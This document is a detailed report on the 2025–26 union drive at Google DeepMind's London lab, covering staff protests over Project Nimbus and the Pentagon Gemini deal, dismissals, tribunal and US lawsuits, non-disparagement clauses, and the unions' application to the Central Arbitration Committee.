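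Parliament removed this requirement in the Employment Rights Act 2025. Since 6 April 2026 a union has only had to show that its members make up at least 10% of the group, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). For a group of 1,000 people at DeepMind, that means 100 members. In any ballot, the union now needs only a majority of the votes cast. Previously, at least 40% of the whole group also had to vote in favour.

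DeepMind's CWU members voted to seek recognition that month, and the unions wrote to Google on 5 May. No published account describes organisers waiting for the new rules, but the change made seeking recognition for DeepMind much more realistic and helps explain why more than a year passed between the first reports of the drive and the formal request.

### Why staff moved from petitions to a union

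Google could legally ignore a petition, but it would have to negotiate with a recognised union, at least about pay, hours and holidays. Staff had appealed to the company's principles and to the sympathy of DeepMind's leaders. By spring 2025 Google had dropped the pledge and Hassabis had defended the change. The Communication Workers Union traces the drive to Google's 2025 decision to abandon its commitments.

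A union also offered some protection to people who were afraid to speak up. The workers who signed the 2021 letter had done so anonymously. When Unite and the CWU collected signatures for recognition at Google UK, they promised that Google would not receive the names and told staff that the law protected them when they signed. Only the CAC or Acas would see the details, to check the level of support.

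However, the protection covered union activity and did not give staff a general right to campaign against a customer at work. The engineer who helped organise the petition is relying on other laws, including those on whistleblowing and belief discrimination.

Organisers also thought that DeepMind staff had unusual bargaining power. Two employees told Steinhorn that the company would struggle to replace its researchers, and feared losing them so much that DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years. These conditions are very different from those that brought unions into the rest of Google, and they fit the CWU's description of the drive as mainly ethical. The employees also wanted to organise soon, before AI could do enough of their work for Google to claim it no longer needed them.

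The two employees spoke anonymously and said that the "faceless" student movement in Serbia, which had no single leader, had partly inspired them. Anonymity helps people who fear dismissal, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how many people are active in the campaign and what each of them wants.

Many of the workers who joined the union did so out of concern about Gaza, but others had broader worries. One of Steinhorn's interviewees joined because they feared AI could help authoritarian governments, including that of the United States. Another worker gave The Guardian a similar reason in May 2026, citing military and surveillance uses "both foreign and domestic" (Carroll, 2026, *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*). By then Google had signed its new agreement with the Pentagon, which gave staff who had never campaigned about Israel a reason to join.

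## How has Google treated staff who protested against its work for Israel?

Google dismissed more than 50 American employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus in April 2024. In autumn 2025 a DeepMind engineer who had handed out flyers about Gaza in London lost their job. A year later another, Sofia Liguori, resigned and spoke out despite a contract that forbade her from ever criticising Google. The workers say Google punished or gagged people for objecting, while Google says it acts against misconduct, not opinions. There is good evidence that Google limited how staff could protest, but neither the American lawsuit nor the British tribunal claim is known to have reached a final ruling on whether it broke the law by doing so.

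### The sit-ins of April 2024

Opponents of Nimbus had first circulated petitions, and more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop sponsoring Mind the Tech, a conference that promotes Israel's technology industry. In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer interrupted a speech by the head of Google Israel, shouting that he refused to build technology that "powers genocide, apartheid or surveillance". Security staff escorted him out, according to Courthouse News' *Google employees claim they were unlawfully fired after Palestine demonstration* (2025).

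On 16 April 2024, No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign against the contract, protested at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Fortune (2024) reported that protesters in New York and Sunnyvale staged sit-ins of nearly 10 hours, partly streamed on Twitch.

In Sunnyvale, a group of employees went into the unlocked office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, while he was out. They put up signs telling him to drop Nimbus, along with signs that read "end worker retaliation" and "no AI for military". Security staff cut off their access to the building and asked them to move to a common area on another floor. About 10 left, and five stayed to read out their demands on the livestream. At about 3:30 pm, security told the five that Google had put them on administrative leave and that they had to be out by 5:30. They were still refusing to leave at 7 pm, when police arrested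 them, according to Legal Newsline's account of the court record. Police arrested four more people in New York.

Besides protesting Google's work for Israel, the employees accused the company of tolerating harassment of its Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. On Kurian's whiteboard they posted a link to a written complaint that Google had done little for Muslim employees whose personal information had appeared in the Daily Wire, an American conservative news outlet. The complaint about the treatment of staff later became the legal basis of the workers' lawsuit.

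### The dismissals

Google had fired 28 people by 18 April, and the total passed 50 in the following weeks. Courthouse News quotes termination notices that cited Google's code of conduct and its policies on harassment, discrimination and retaliation. According to the lawsuit, Google accused the employees of "extremely disruptive behavior" and of occupying its workspace without permission, and wrote in some personnel files that they had made colleagues feel unsafe.

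No Tech for Apartheid called the dismissals illegal. It said even the people who refused to leave "did not damage property or threaten other workers", according to the Cupertino Courier (2024). It also said some of those dismissed had not directly taken part in the sit-ins, according to a second report in Fortune (2024). Google replied that it had investigated each person individually. It later said it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it dismissed was "directly and definitively involved", HR Dive reported.

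Google's case is strongest against the nine people police arrested. Many employers would dismiss someone who occupied an executive's office and ignored several requests to leave, whatever they were protesting. But more than 40 of those Google dismissed were not arrested. Some had left when security told them to, and others had acted as "security liaisons" between the protesters and the guards. Google has not published its evidence about each person, so outsiders cannot tell how many lost their jobs for disrupting work and how many for helping or standing nearby.

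### The American legal claims

About two weeks after the sit-ins, former employees filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the American labour regulator. American law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. So the charge described the protest as peaceful and tied it "directly and explicitly" to the employees' own working conditions, according to National Review. It covered people Google had punished for "perceived participation" as well as actual participants. Google called the former employees' behaviour "completely unacceptable". HR Dive reported that the charge was still open in September 2025.

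Nine former employees also sued Google in a federal court in California in April 2025, on behalf of everyone it had dismissed over the protests. They want their jobs back and compensation for lost wages. They rely mainly on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans workplace discrimination on grounds such as religion and national origin, and retaliation against employees who oppose it.

To win under Title VII, the workers need to show that they were protesting against discrimination at Google and that Google dismissed them for it. The law does not give employees a similar right to oppose their employer's customers. "We had a protected right to oppose that kind of discrimination," Rachel Westrick, one of the nine, told Courthouse News. Most of the banners were about Nimbus and military AI, which makes the discrimination claim harder to argue. But one objected to retaliation against workers,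 and the demands read out on the livestream included an end to the bullying of Arab, Palestinian and Muslim staff.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that civil rights law does not protect employees who turn the workplace into a "raucous theatre", according to Law360's *Anderson et al v. Google LLC*. Even an employee who opposes real discrimination can lose protection by protesting unreasonably, and courts weigh the protest against the employer's interest in running its business.

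On 18 September 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman let the Title VII claim go ahead. She wrote that whether conduct was reasonable depends heavily on the facts, which neither side had yet had a chance to establish, and that the courts in all the cases Google cited had ruled at a later stage. She dismissed a claim under San Francisco's police code. She also dismissed the claims under New York law, because none of the nine lived or worked in New York. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025) suggests that all the state-law claims failed, but Legal Newsline and HR Dive both report that some survived.

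The ruling was a limited victory. Judge Freeman did not find that Google had retaliated against anyone. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could amount to a breach of the law, as she had explained three days earlier in the Northern District of California case *Anderson v. Google LLC* (2025). The workers planned to add five more plaintiffs, which could revive the New York claims. As of early December 2026 there was no public report of a trial, a settlement or a further ruling on Google's conduct.

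### The DeepMind engineer who lost their job in 2025

The engineer in the London case, who is of Palestinian heritage, raised Google's work for the Israeli military in internal forums, emails and flyers, and urged colleagues to join UTAW, but did not take part in an office occupation.

Accounts of the engineer's meetings with human resources staff differ slightly. Computer Weekly reported that the staff "actively discouraged" messages that criticised the new AI Principles or linked Google to Gaza, while Foxglove wrote only that the engineer got "the strong impression" that Google discouraged them. The difference could matter at a hearing, because an explicit instruction would be stronger evidence of silencing than an impression.

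The dismissal followed more leafleting. Computer Weekly dates it to September 2025 and Foxglove dates it to October. Google reportedly concluded that the engineer had resigned. It publicly disputed the engineer's account but did not say which facts were wrong.

Google's assurance that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with company policies protects employees less than it seems to, because Google writes the policies. If those policies allow managers to stop employees from linking Google to the war, Google could dismiss someone for expressing an opinion without contradicting its assurance.

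### What the engineer would have to prove

The engineer has brought claims for unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and whistleblowing detriment in an English employment tribunal. Each claim has a different legal test, so the engineer could win one and lose the others.

An employee who lost a job in 2025 normally needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. If Google maintains that the engineer resigned, the engineer must first prove that they were dismissed. A resignation can count as a dismissal if the employer had seriously broken the contract. Google would then have to show a potentially fair reason, such as misconduct. The tribunal would ask whether Google investigated properly and whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the engineer, rather than decide what it would have done in Google's place. An employer that gave a clear warning about flyers would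 be in a better position than one that left the rules vague.

The discrimination claim rests on the engineer's belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, but not every opinion qualifies. Under a test from *Grainger v Nicholson*, a 2009 case about an employee's belief in man-made climate change, the belief must meet five conditions:

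- the person genuinely holds it;
- it is a belief and not just an opinion based on the information available at present;
- it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life;
- it is cogent and serious;
- it is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's dignity and rights.

A belief about complicity in war crimes seems likely to qualify as a protected belief. A narrower claim, such as that Google's cloud services assist Israel, looks more like an opinion based on present information. The harder question is probably why the engineer lost the job. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), which concerned a school employee's Facebook posts, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may act against the way someone expresses a protected belief, but only if the expression was objectionable and the response proportionate. Google could argue that it objected to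 the repeated leafleting rather than the belief. The tribunal would then need to consider what the flyers said, who received them and whether a lesser penalty would have been enough.

The whistleblowing claim depends on whether the engineer made a "protected disclosure". This means giving information, not just an opinion, that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as breach of a legal obligation. The engineer must also have suffered a detriment, meaning worse treatment such as a threat or a warning, and the disclosure must have materially influenced it. A separate rule makes a dismissal automatically unfair if a protected disclosure was the main reason for it.

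According to Foxglove, the engineer was warning that Google was failing in a legal duty to prevent genocide. Google could answer that the Genocide Convention puts this duty on states, not companies. The claim could still succeed, because a whistleblower can be wrong about the law as long as the belief was reasonable. An email to a manager is a stronger basis for the claim than a flyer for colleagues, because the law most readily protects workers who report wrongdoing to their employer. It may also matter whether the flyers contained specific facts or mostly condemned the company.

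Published descriptions of the case do not include a claim that Google dismissed the engineer for union activity, although British law makes such a dismissal automatically unfair. The engineer's lawyers may have thought the protest was a more likely reason for the dismissal than the union recruiting. The case is therefore poor evidence that Google punishes people for joining or promoting a union. Google says it respects every employee's right to join one and does not treat members differently.

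A win for the engineer would not establish that Israel has committed genocide or that Google helped it to do so. The tribunal can examine what the engineer believed and why Google acted without deciding whether either claim is true. It could award compensation or order Google to take the engineer back, but it could not order Google to leave Nimbus. As of early December 2026 there was no public report of a ruling.

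### Sofia Liguori's protest and resignation

Liguori told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in May 2023. Her team looked for beneficial uses of AI, and she worked on using it to run electricity grids more efficiently. She learned more about the contract while on maternity leave during the war. Shortly after returning in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask, "How can we do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus?"

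The letter said that Google was "officially recognized and listed" as complicit in genocide. This probably referred to Francesca Albanese's report, and "officially" overstates the standing of a special rapporteur's conclusions.

Liguori asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted posts containing the word "genocide" for breaking a ban on "aggressive language". Breese writes that openDemocracy, a British news site, has seen the letter, but cites only Liguori for the deletions.

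They would be a real restriction if they happened as she describes. An employee could share an article about Nimbus, but not one that named the crime they thought Google was assisting. Other staff might have found the word offensive, as Google co-founder Sergey Brin did, and managers have a legitimate interest in keeping such arguments civil. But a rule against aggressive language usually concerns how employees speak to each other, and applying it to the wording of news articles would also have limited what they could discuss.

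Liguori did not lose her job over her protests. She stayed for more than a year after the letter, and in spring 2026, while still employed, she commented on the Pentagon deal to Bloomberg under her own name, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Her case makes it harder to argue that Google removes everyone who objects. It does not show that Google treated the London engineer fairly, since the two protested in different ways and Google may have responded more harshly to the flyers than to online posts.

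Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, Biddle reported. She formally resigned on 20 October 2026. In a letter to colleagues she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the laboratory's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Her reasons included the American and Israeli contracts, and by then she also objected to the race to build general-purpose AI.

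In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori said she felt her work on energy had become part of Google's "ethics washing". The interview also describes failed attempts to hold executives to account. Other DeepMind staff have given similar accounts of their petitions and town halls. Managers sometimes replied to staff but did not give the protesters what they wanted, and in Liguori's case a manager would not let a team discuss the subject.

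### The lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori's contract contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred her from criticising the company even after she left. She had expected that Google might dismiss her for her activism, but told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She broke the clause anyway by giving interviews.

Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar wording. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November 2026 after examining one of the contracts and interviewing two employees. It is not known how many DeepMind staff have the clause.

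That week a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Google had also recently stopped extending the ban beyond employment in its contracts for new staff. A spokesperson said Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

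The clause is the best evidence for the claim that Google silenced staff, because its existence does not depend on one person's account of a meeting. But it covered criticism of every kind, and Liguori joined five months before the war in Gaza began, so Google probably did not write it to suppress protests about Israel. There is no public report that Google has sued anyone for breaking it. One employee told the Post that if the clause was not enforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause could intimidate staff even if Google never used it, but it is harder to show that Google intended this.

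British law already prevents employers from using such clauses to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, even after the worker leaves. But much of what Liguori has said about Google may fall outside this protection. Her description of her own work on energy as "building the nice face of the devil", for example, is a moral judgement and does not disclose information about wrongdoing. Without Google's promise, a former employee would have to guess which criticisms a court would protect.

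Staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts as well, so that they don't have to rely on an executive's statement. Their caution is reasonable. Reports differ on whether Google said that it does not apply the clause to former staff, will not enforce it or does not plan to enforce it. The last version would make it easier for Google to change its mind. A court might hold Google to a clear promise that a former employee had relied on, but the employee would first have to go through the dispute that the promise was supposed to prevent.

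Liguori's decision to speak publicly seems to have led Google to concede this point within about two weeks, whereas years of internal letters had not changed its position on Nimbus. Google gave up much less by making this concession than it would have by leaving the contract. The concession also does nothing for current DeepMind staff, whose contracts can still forbid public criticism. This helps explain why they usually speak to reporters anonymously and leave most public statements to union officials, whom Google does not employ.

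## How much of the campaign is about Israel, and how much about the US military?

DeepMind staff in London were joining the CWU over Gaza and the dropped weapons pledge a year before Google agreed to classified work for the Pentagon, so the Pentagon deal cannot have started the union drive. The deal probably explains some of the drive's support by spring 2026 and much of the press attention. Neither union appears to have published a survey of its members, so outsiders can't tell how many joined because of Israel and how many because of the United States.

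### The Pentagon deal and the letter against it

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees sent a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a deal that would put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. They worked at DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The sentences that news outlets quoted from the letter concern the United States and do not mention Israel.

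Google confirmed the next day that it had signed, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes wording that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cited experts who thought this placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove safeguards in its models if they blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

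Google called the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. OpenAI, xAI and several other companies had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products, so Google had reason to think refusing would cost it money.

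As with Project Nimbus, critics object that Google can't restrict how the Pentagon uses its AI or see much of that use. Guancha reports that Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto these uses and seemed to know little about them.

The two contracts differ for DeepMind staff, though, because Google confirmed that it was selling Gemini, the model they build, to the Pentagon for classified work. The evidence that the Israeli military has used Gemini is an internal request for access and a former employee's complaint about a contractor. The American deal therefore gave organisers their first example of a military sale of DeepMind's own product that Google did not dispute.

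The researcher who spoke to Nolan did not think Gemini was about to fly drones, since current language models are too large and slow to run on one. The researcher was more worried that if companies get used to handing over general-purpose AI with few limits, it will be harder to tighten the terms when the models are more capable.

By 4 May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to the same researcher. The researcher also said that many staff had still not heard of the deal because Google had never clearly announced it internally. DeepMind's 2024 letter, prompted by Google's contract with the Israeli Ministry of Defense, had nearly 200 signatures, but the totals are hard to compare because the 2026 letter was open to staff across Google.

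A petition from late February 2026 is a better comparison. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how it asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any Pentagon deal that crossed certain "red lines". About 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed within a day or two. Work for the US military could evidently mobilise roughly as many of these researchers as work for Israel had.

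### Did the union vote come before the deal?

The order of events was probably as follows:

- **April 2025:** The Financial Times reports that about 300 DeepMind staff in London have sought to join the CWU.
- **Late February 2026:** DeepMind staff discuss press reports that Google is close to a classified deal with the Pentagon.
- **April 2026:** CWU members at DeepMind vote to seek recognition.
- **27 April 2026:** More than 600 employees send their letter to Pichai.
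- **28 April 2026:** Google confirms the Pentagon deal.
- **1 May 2026:** The Pentagon announces its agreements with Google and other AI companies.
- **5 May 2026:** The CWU and Unite ask Google for recognition.

The date of the vote is the least certain. The Guardian put it in April, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. But the Communication Workers Union wrote on 20 May that its members had voted "earlier this month". If that is right, they voted in the first few days of May, after Google had signed. April seems more likely, because the Guardian connects the vote to reports that a deal was close, and that connection would make little sense once Google had confirmed the deal. The union's press office may have confused the vote with the request of 5 May.

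If the vote took place in April, Engadget's headline is slightly wrong, because members would have been reacting to the prospect of a deal rather than the deal itself. That prospect could still have influenced them, since staff had known about the negotiations for weeks and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had been in the news since February. The timing of the vote is therefore poor evidence against the US military deal as a cause. The Financial Times report from the previous year is much better evidence, because it describes a union drive that was already under way before any such deal was expected.

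### How news outlets framed the request

News outlets described the same event, often from the same CWU statement, and gave readers quite different impressions of what it was about.

| Report | Military named in the headline | Military named in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The National | Israeli | Both |
| Middle East Eye | Both, Israel first | Both |
| Computer Weekly | Both, Israel first | Both |
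| Alliance News | Neither | Both |
| Nolan, in Fortune | US | Both |
| Carroll, in Novara Media | US | Both, with more on Israel |
| Semafor | Neither | US |

The National's headline presented the dispute as being about Israel alone. Semafor's short item did not mention Israel's part in it. Sky News named both militaries in its headline, with Israel first. The Guardian's report, going by Engadget's summary, gave most weight to the Pentagon.

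Editors probably chose what would interest their readers. The National is based in Abu Dhabi, and Middle East Eye covers the region. Fortune and Semafor are American, and the Pentagon deal was still a big story a week later. Headline counts are therefore a poor guide to what mattered to the staff. The CWU's statement gave Israel and the US military equal weight in a single sentence.

The Communication Workers Union mentioned neither Israel nor the US military in its release of 20 May, so it doesn't support either explanation. The union was about to enter talks with Google, and may have thought the dropped pledge was easier to raise with an employer than a war. There is no sign that the union withdrew its demand about Israel. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* still listed the demand after Google's refusal, though the journalist may have carried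 it over from earlier coverage.

### The reasons staff gave

Employees repeatedly mentioned Gaza to reporters. "Our technology helped the IDF," said one worker whom Carroll quoted. "I want AI to benefit humanity, not to facilitate a genocide." The worker did not explain how the technology had helped, and Israel denies that it is committing genocide. The developer who spoke to The National mentioned Gaza and the Pentagon deal together, and said that colleagues who had joined DeepMind to do good felt "quite betrayed".

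Other staff objected to the American government's conduct in 2026. According to Engadget, they cited its "capricious Iran war" and its feud with Anthropic as evidence that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner". Someone with this objection might accept the same contract under a different president. Another motive was fear of AI in the hands of authoritarian governments.

The dropped pledge seems to have mattered to people with quite different politics, and a person could join the union over it without having a firm view on either military. The DeepMind employee who wrote for ZNetwork traced "much of the interest in organising" to it, and complained that Google had not consulted DeepMind's safety and responsibility team before making the change. The employee saw this as part of a wider pattern of Google rewriting policies for commercial reasons and controlling the laboratory more closely.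 A colleague told Nolan that unionising might help DeepMind's and Google's leaders "grow a spine" about the values they had publicly endorsed.

Job security probably mattered less at DeepMind than elsewhere in Google. The ZNetwork employee mentioned redundancies but also wrote that staff were well paid. Organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before AI could replace researchers, but they were thinking partly of their bargaining power, which they would also need for the ethical demands.

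Some opponents of the Pentagon deal did not object to all military work. Turner wrote to Google's executives that there was "no problem" with Google working for lawful administrations of either American party. Turner also drafted a 25-page proposal of contract terms and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon, and passed it to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Turner's campaign began in January 2026 over killings by American immigration officers and was separate from the British union drive, so it is only indirect evidence of what CWU members think.

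Staff in London may hold a similar range of opinions. The CWU's statement asked for an end to all use of Google's AI by the US military, but the pledge it wanted restored never ruled out military customers. The organisers who spoke to Steinhorn wanted a right to refuse work on technology that would let militaries automate killing without restraint, or help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. An employee who is content for an army to use Gemini for translation could support the pledge and the right to refuse, but not the CWU's demand to end all US military use.

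Many members probably had more than one reason. According to Breese, Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before resigning, became an activist over Gaza and decided to leave on the day of the Pentagon deal. Reporters emphasised different but compatible parts of her story. Biddle's headline mentioned only the Pentagon contract, Breese's mentioned Gaza, and Steinhorn wrote that she had resigned over the lack of human oversight in automated killing.

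### What each cause contributed

Concern about Israel is the issue most likely to have helped start the union drive. Google's sales to the Israeli Ministry of Defense prompted the DeepMind letter of 2024, and in 2025 organisers told the Financial Times that the sales were one of the two main reasons for the drive. In December 2026, Steinhorn wrote that "much of the impetus" had come from concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. These accounts span more than two years and agree, but they come mostly from organisers and their supporters. Steinhorn's is based on interviews with two current employees and Liguori.

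The case for the dropped pledge as the main cause is nearly as strong. The CWU and the ZNetwork employee both give it as the main reason people began to organise, although the employee adds that unease about Nimbus came first. The two causes are hard to separate because staff had relied on the pledge when they objected to military customers such as Israel. The sources support treating both as major causes in 2025 but don't establish which was larger.

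The Pentagon deal came too late to have started the campaign, but it probably brought in new members. The Communication Workers Union said in May 2026 that "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees had joined "in previous months". Those months included the war with Iran, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Google's own negotiations. But the union did not say how many had joined or why, and it had an interest in making the growth sound impressive just before talks with Google.

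It is less clear that the unions made their request in May because of Google's deal with the Pentagon. Easier rules for union recognition took effect on 6 April, which would have been a good reason to act that spring even if Google had turned the Pentagon down. The deal may still have affected how many people voted yes and how widely newspapers covered the request.

The CWU could settle some of this by publishing its monthly membership figures at DeepMind. If most of the 300 people in the 2025 report did join, a large part of the membership predates the American deal. A sharp rise after February 2026 would suggest that the Pentagon mattered more than the organisers' accounts imply. The figures would not show whether people joined because of Gaza or because of the pledge.

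## What has happened since the letter?

Google refused to recognise the unions on 19 May 2026, and months of talks did not change its position. On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which can impose recognition. As of early December there was no public report of a decision, a ballot date or a result. No published account shows Google and the unions discussing the Israeli contract. Organisers reportedly plan to raise it once they win recognition.

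### Google's refusal in May

DeepMind told the news agency AFP that it had declined the unions' request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". It had offered to meet through Acas instead, which a spokesperson called "a standard next step", according to Morningstar.

The Israeli contract was not under negotiation at this point, and the spokesperson neither accepted nor rejected the demand to end Israeli use of Google's AI. Unite and the CWU had named the same three subjects in their own petition at Google UK, and an employer answering a recognition request only has to say whether it will bargain, so this was not necessarily an evasion. But the wording suited Google because it made a campaign about military customers sound like an ordinary pay dispute.

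The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer of talks and expected them to lead to a formal ballot "in the coming months". Six months later, organisers still expected a ballot within months.

Google's offer caused some of that delay because, as Muvija M pointed out, it postponed the legal route to recognition. The unions also chose to wait. The initial 20 working days for talks ran out on 17 June, allowing for the bank holiday in late May. The first meeting took place two weeks later, so the two sides had presumably agreed to extend the deadline.

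### The first meeting

*Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026), a WIRED report, described a meeting on 1 July between union officers, DeepMind employees, the company's human resources staff and a third-party mediator. Khalili wrote that the mediator "arbitrated" the negotiations, but Acas can only help the two sides reach an agreement, not impose one.

No senior DeepMind executive attended. John Chadfield of the CWU called this "a leading indicator that a company isn't engaging in good faith" and said negotiations had "stalled at an early stage". Al Verney, a DeepMind spokesperson, denied that they had stalled. Verney said "the appropriate representatives" had attended and the parties had agreed on next steps for defining which staff the unions wanted to represent.

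Both accounts could be accurate. HR normally works out which jobs belong in a bargaining unit, and a company would not usually send its chief executive to do it. But the staff had complaints about weapons, surveillance and military customers, and HR had no power to settle those. From the staff's point of view, a meeting without executives could achieve very little.

At a meeting, a DeepMind employee read out a letter on behalf of colleagues who supported the union. They wrote that Google had treated them "as a problem handed off to HR". HR representatives interrupted the reading twice, according to several people who knew about the meeting.

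The letter also accused Google of shutting down or reconfiguring internal chat forums and of preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. It said HR had "reprimanded" people who tried to get around the restrictions. An anonymous employee who helped draft the letter told Khalili that "the intention was to intimidate".

WIRED saw the letter, so there is little doubt that staff made these accusations. There is less evidence that the accusations are true, because they all come from supporters of the union. Verney did not directly address the chat forums, saying only that employees had "a variety of other channels" for discussing their views. A company can have good reasons to limit replies to an announcement that reaches thousands of people, but closing a forum because staff were using it to organise would be much harder to defend.

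Khalili's report does not mention Israel. The passages quoted from the letter are about how managers had treated staff, and DeepMind described the meeting's business only as defining the group. Somebody may have mentioned the Israeli contract at the meeting, but there is no sign that Google was willing to negotiate about it.

Chadfield said after the meeting that both sides needed to make concessions and that Google was offering "no concessions whatsoever". He did not say publicly what the unions were prepared to give up. He said employees would go to the CAC if the talks made no progress.

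### From July to November

More meetings followed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a later WIRED report. The meetings left staff feeling that Google did not take their demands seriously, but very little else about them is public.

Employees who support the union told Steinhorn that DeepMind first argued that unions were undemocratic. They said it later argued that staff could legally bargain over holiday, pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they worked on. The legal argument is the clearest sign that the subject of military customers had come up between the two sides in some form. It also suggests that Google responded by denying that the subject belonged in the negotiations. Steinhorn does not quote a DeepMind document or spokesperson on the argument.

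The same employees described managers as "timid" about opposing the union, especially after Sofia Liguori resigned in October and spoke publicly about Google's military contracts and her own employment contract. Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering changing existing contracts to address the lifetime ban on criticism, which would go further than the promise not to enforce it. The employees thought the bad publicity might have made managers more cautious.

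This is quite different from July, when staff described intimidation. Managers may have softened their approach between July and December, or the two sets of employees may have had different experiences. Either way, the gentler tone did not lead to an agreement on recognition.

### The agreement with Prospect

On 2 November, ten days before the CWU and Unite went to the CAC, a different union, Prospect, announced a deal with Google. The deal lets Prospect speak to Google's British staff (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*), both in person and online, and hold sessions at the company's offices about joining the union.

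A legal right for unions to enter workplaces and recruit had come into force the previous Friday, 30 October, and employers that keep refusing can face fines of up to £500,000, according to Stan. Google therefore gave Prospect something that the law would probably have required anyway. This is a simpler explanation for the timing than Google changing its mind about unions or favouring one less interested in Israel. Meta had signed a similar agreement with Prospect in September, covering about 5,000 British staff.

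The agreement gives Prospect access, but the union would still have to sign up enough members and then seek recognition, as the CWU and Unite are doing now. Mike Clancy, Prospect's general secretary, called the agreement "a powerful signal of intent" that the union could successfully negotiate with the largest technology companies. A Google spokesperson said it built on "our established work with internal employee representative groups", which makes the agreement sound like a continuation of what Google already did.

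Nothing in the published terms concerns Israel or military customers. Prospect wants a say in how Google "rolls out AI", in Stan's words, but this refers to AI in the workplace, not to what Google Cloud sells to governments.

The agreement could still affect the DeepMind campaign indirectly. It covers Google's UK offices in general, so DeepMind staff who want a union but dislike the focus on military contracts may now find it easier to join Prospect. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The CWU and Unite could also use the new right of access to recruit, but neither has announced an agreement with Google.

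### The application of 12 November

The CWU and Unite applied to the CAC, and WIRED saw the application. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot whose result Google would have to respect.

In the Central Arbitration Committee's form *Application under Part 1 of Schedule A1* (2026), a union asks the committee to decide whether the proposed bargaining unit is appropriate and whether a majority of workers in that unit support the union. A ballot is one way to answer the second question. Neither question concerns the employer's customers or contracts, so the Israeli contract was not before the committee.

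WIRED reported, however, that the employees object in particular to Google's agreements with the US and Israeli militaries, and that they intend to demand that Google back out of both if they win. In May, WIRED had said only that a demand about Israel was likely. The newer report still doesn't make clear whether they want Google to leave Project Nimbus altogether or to stop serving the military under it.

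Organisers also emailed all UK staff on 12 November, urging them to take part in the ballot. They wrote that they wanted a union, collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". The passage WIRED quoted does not name a country or a contract. A broad message makes sense for winning over colleagues who may disagree about Gaza, but it also means a large vote in favour would not show how many staff want Google to stop selling to Israel.

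Chadfield told WIRED that DeepMind's employees had "been ignored". He said management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to HR and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind did send people to the talks, so it did not literally refuse to come to the table. Chadfield was objecting, as he had in July, to who those people were.

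Tom Hewett, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, replied that the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union and had "acted in good faith from the outset". He also said it had "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". This is a rare public reference to staff who oppose the union. Google did not say how many there are or what they object to, and the published reports mention no opposing group.

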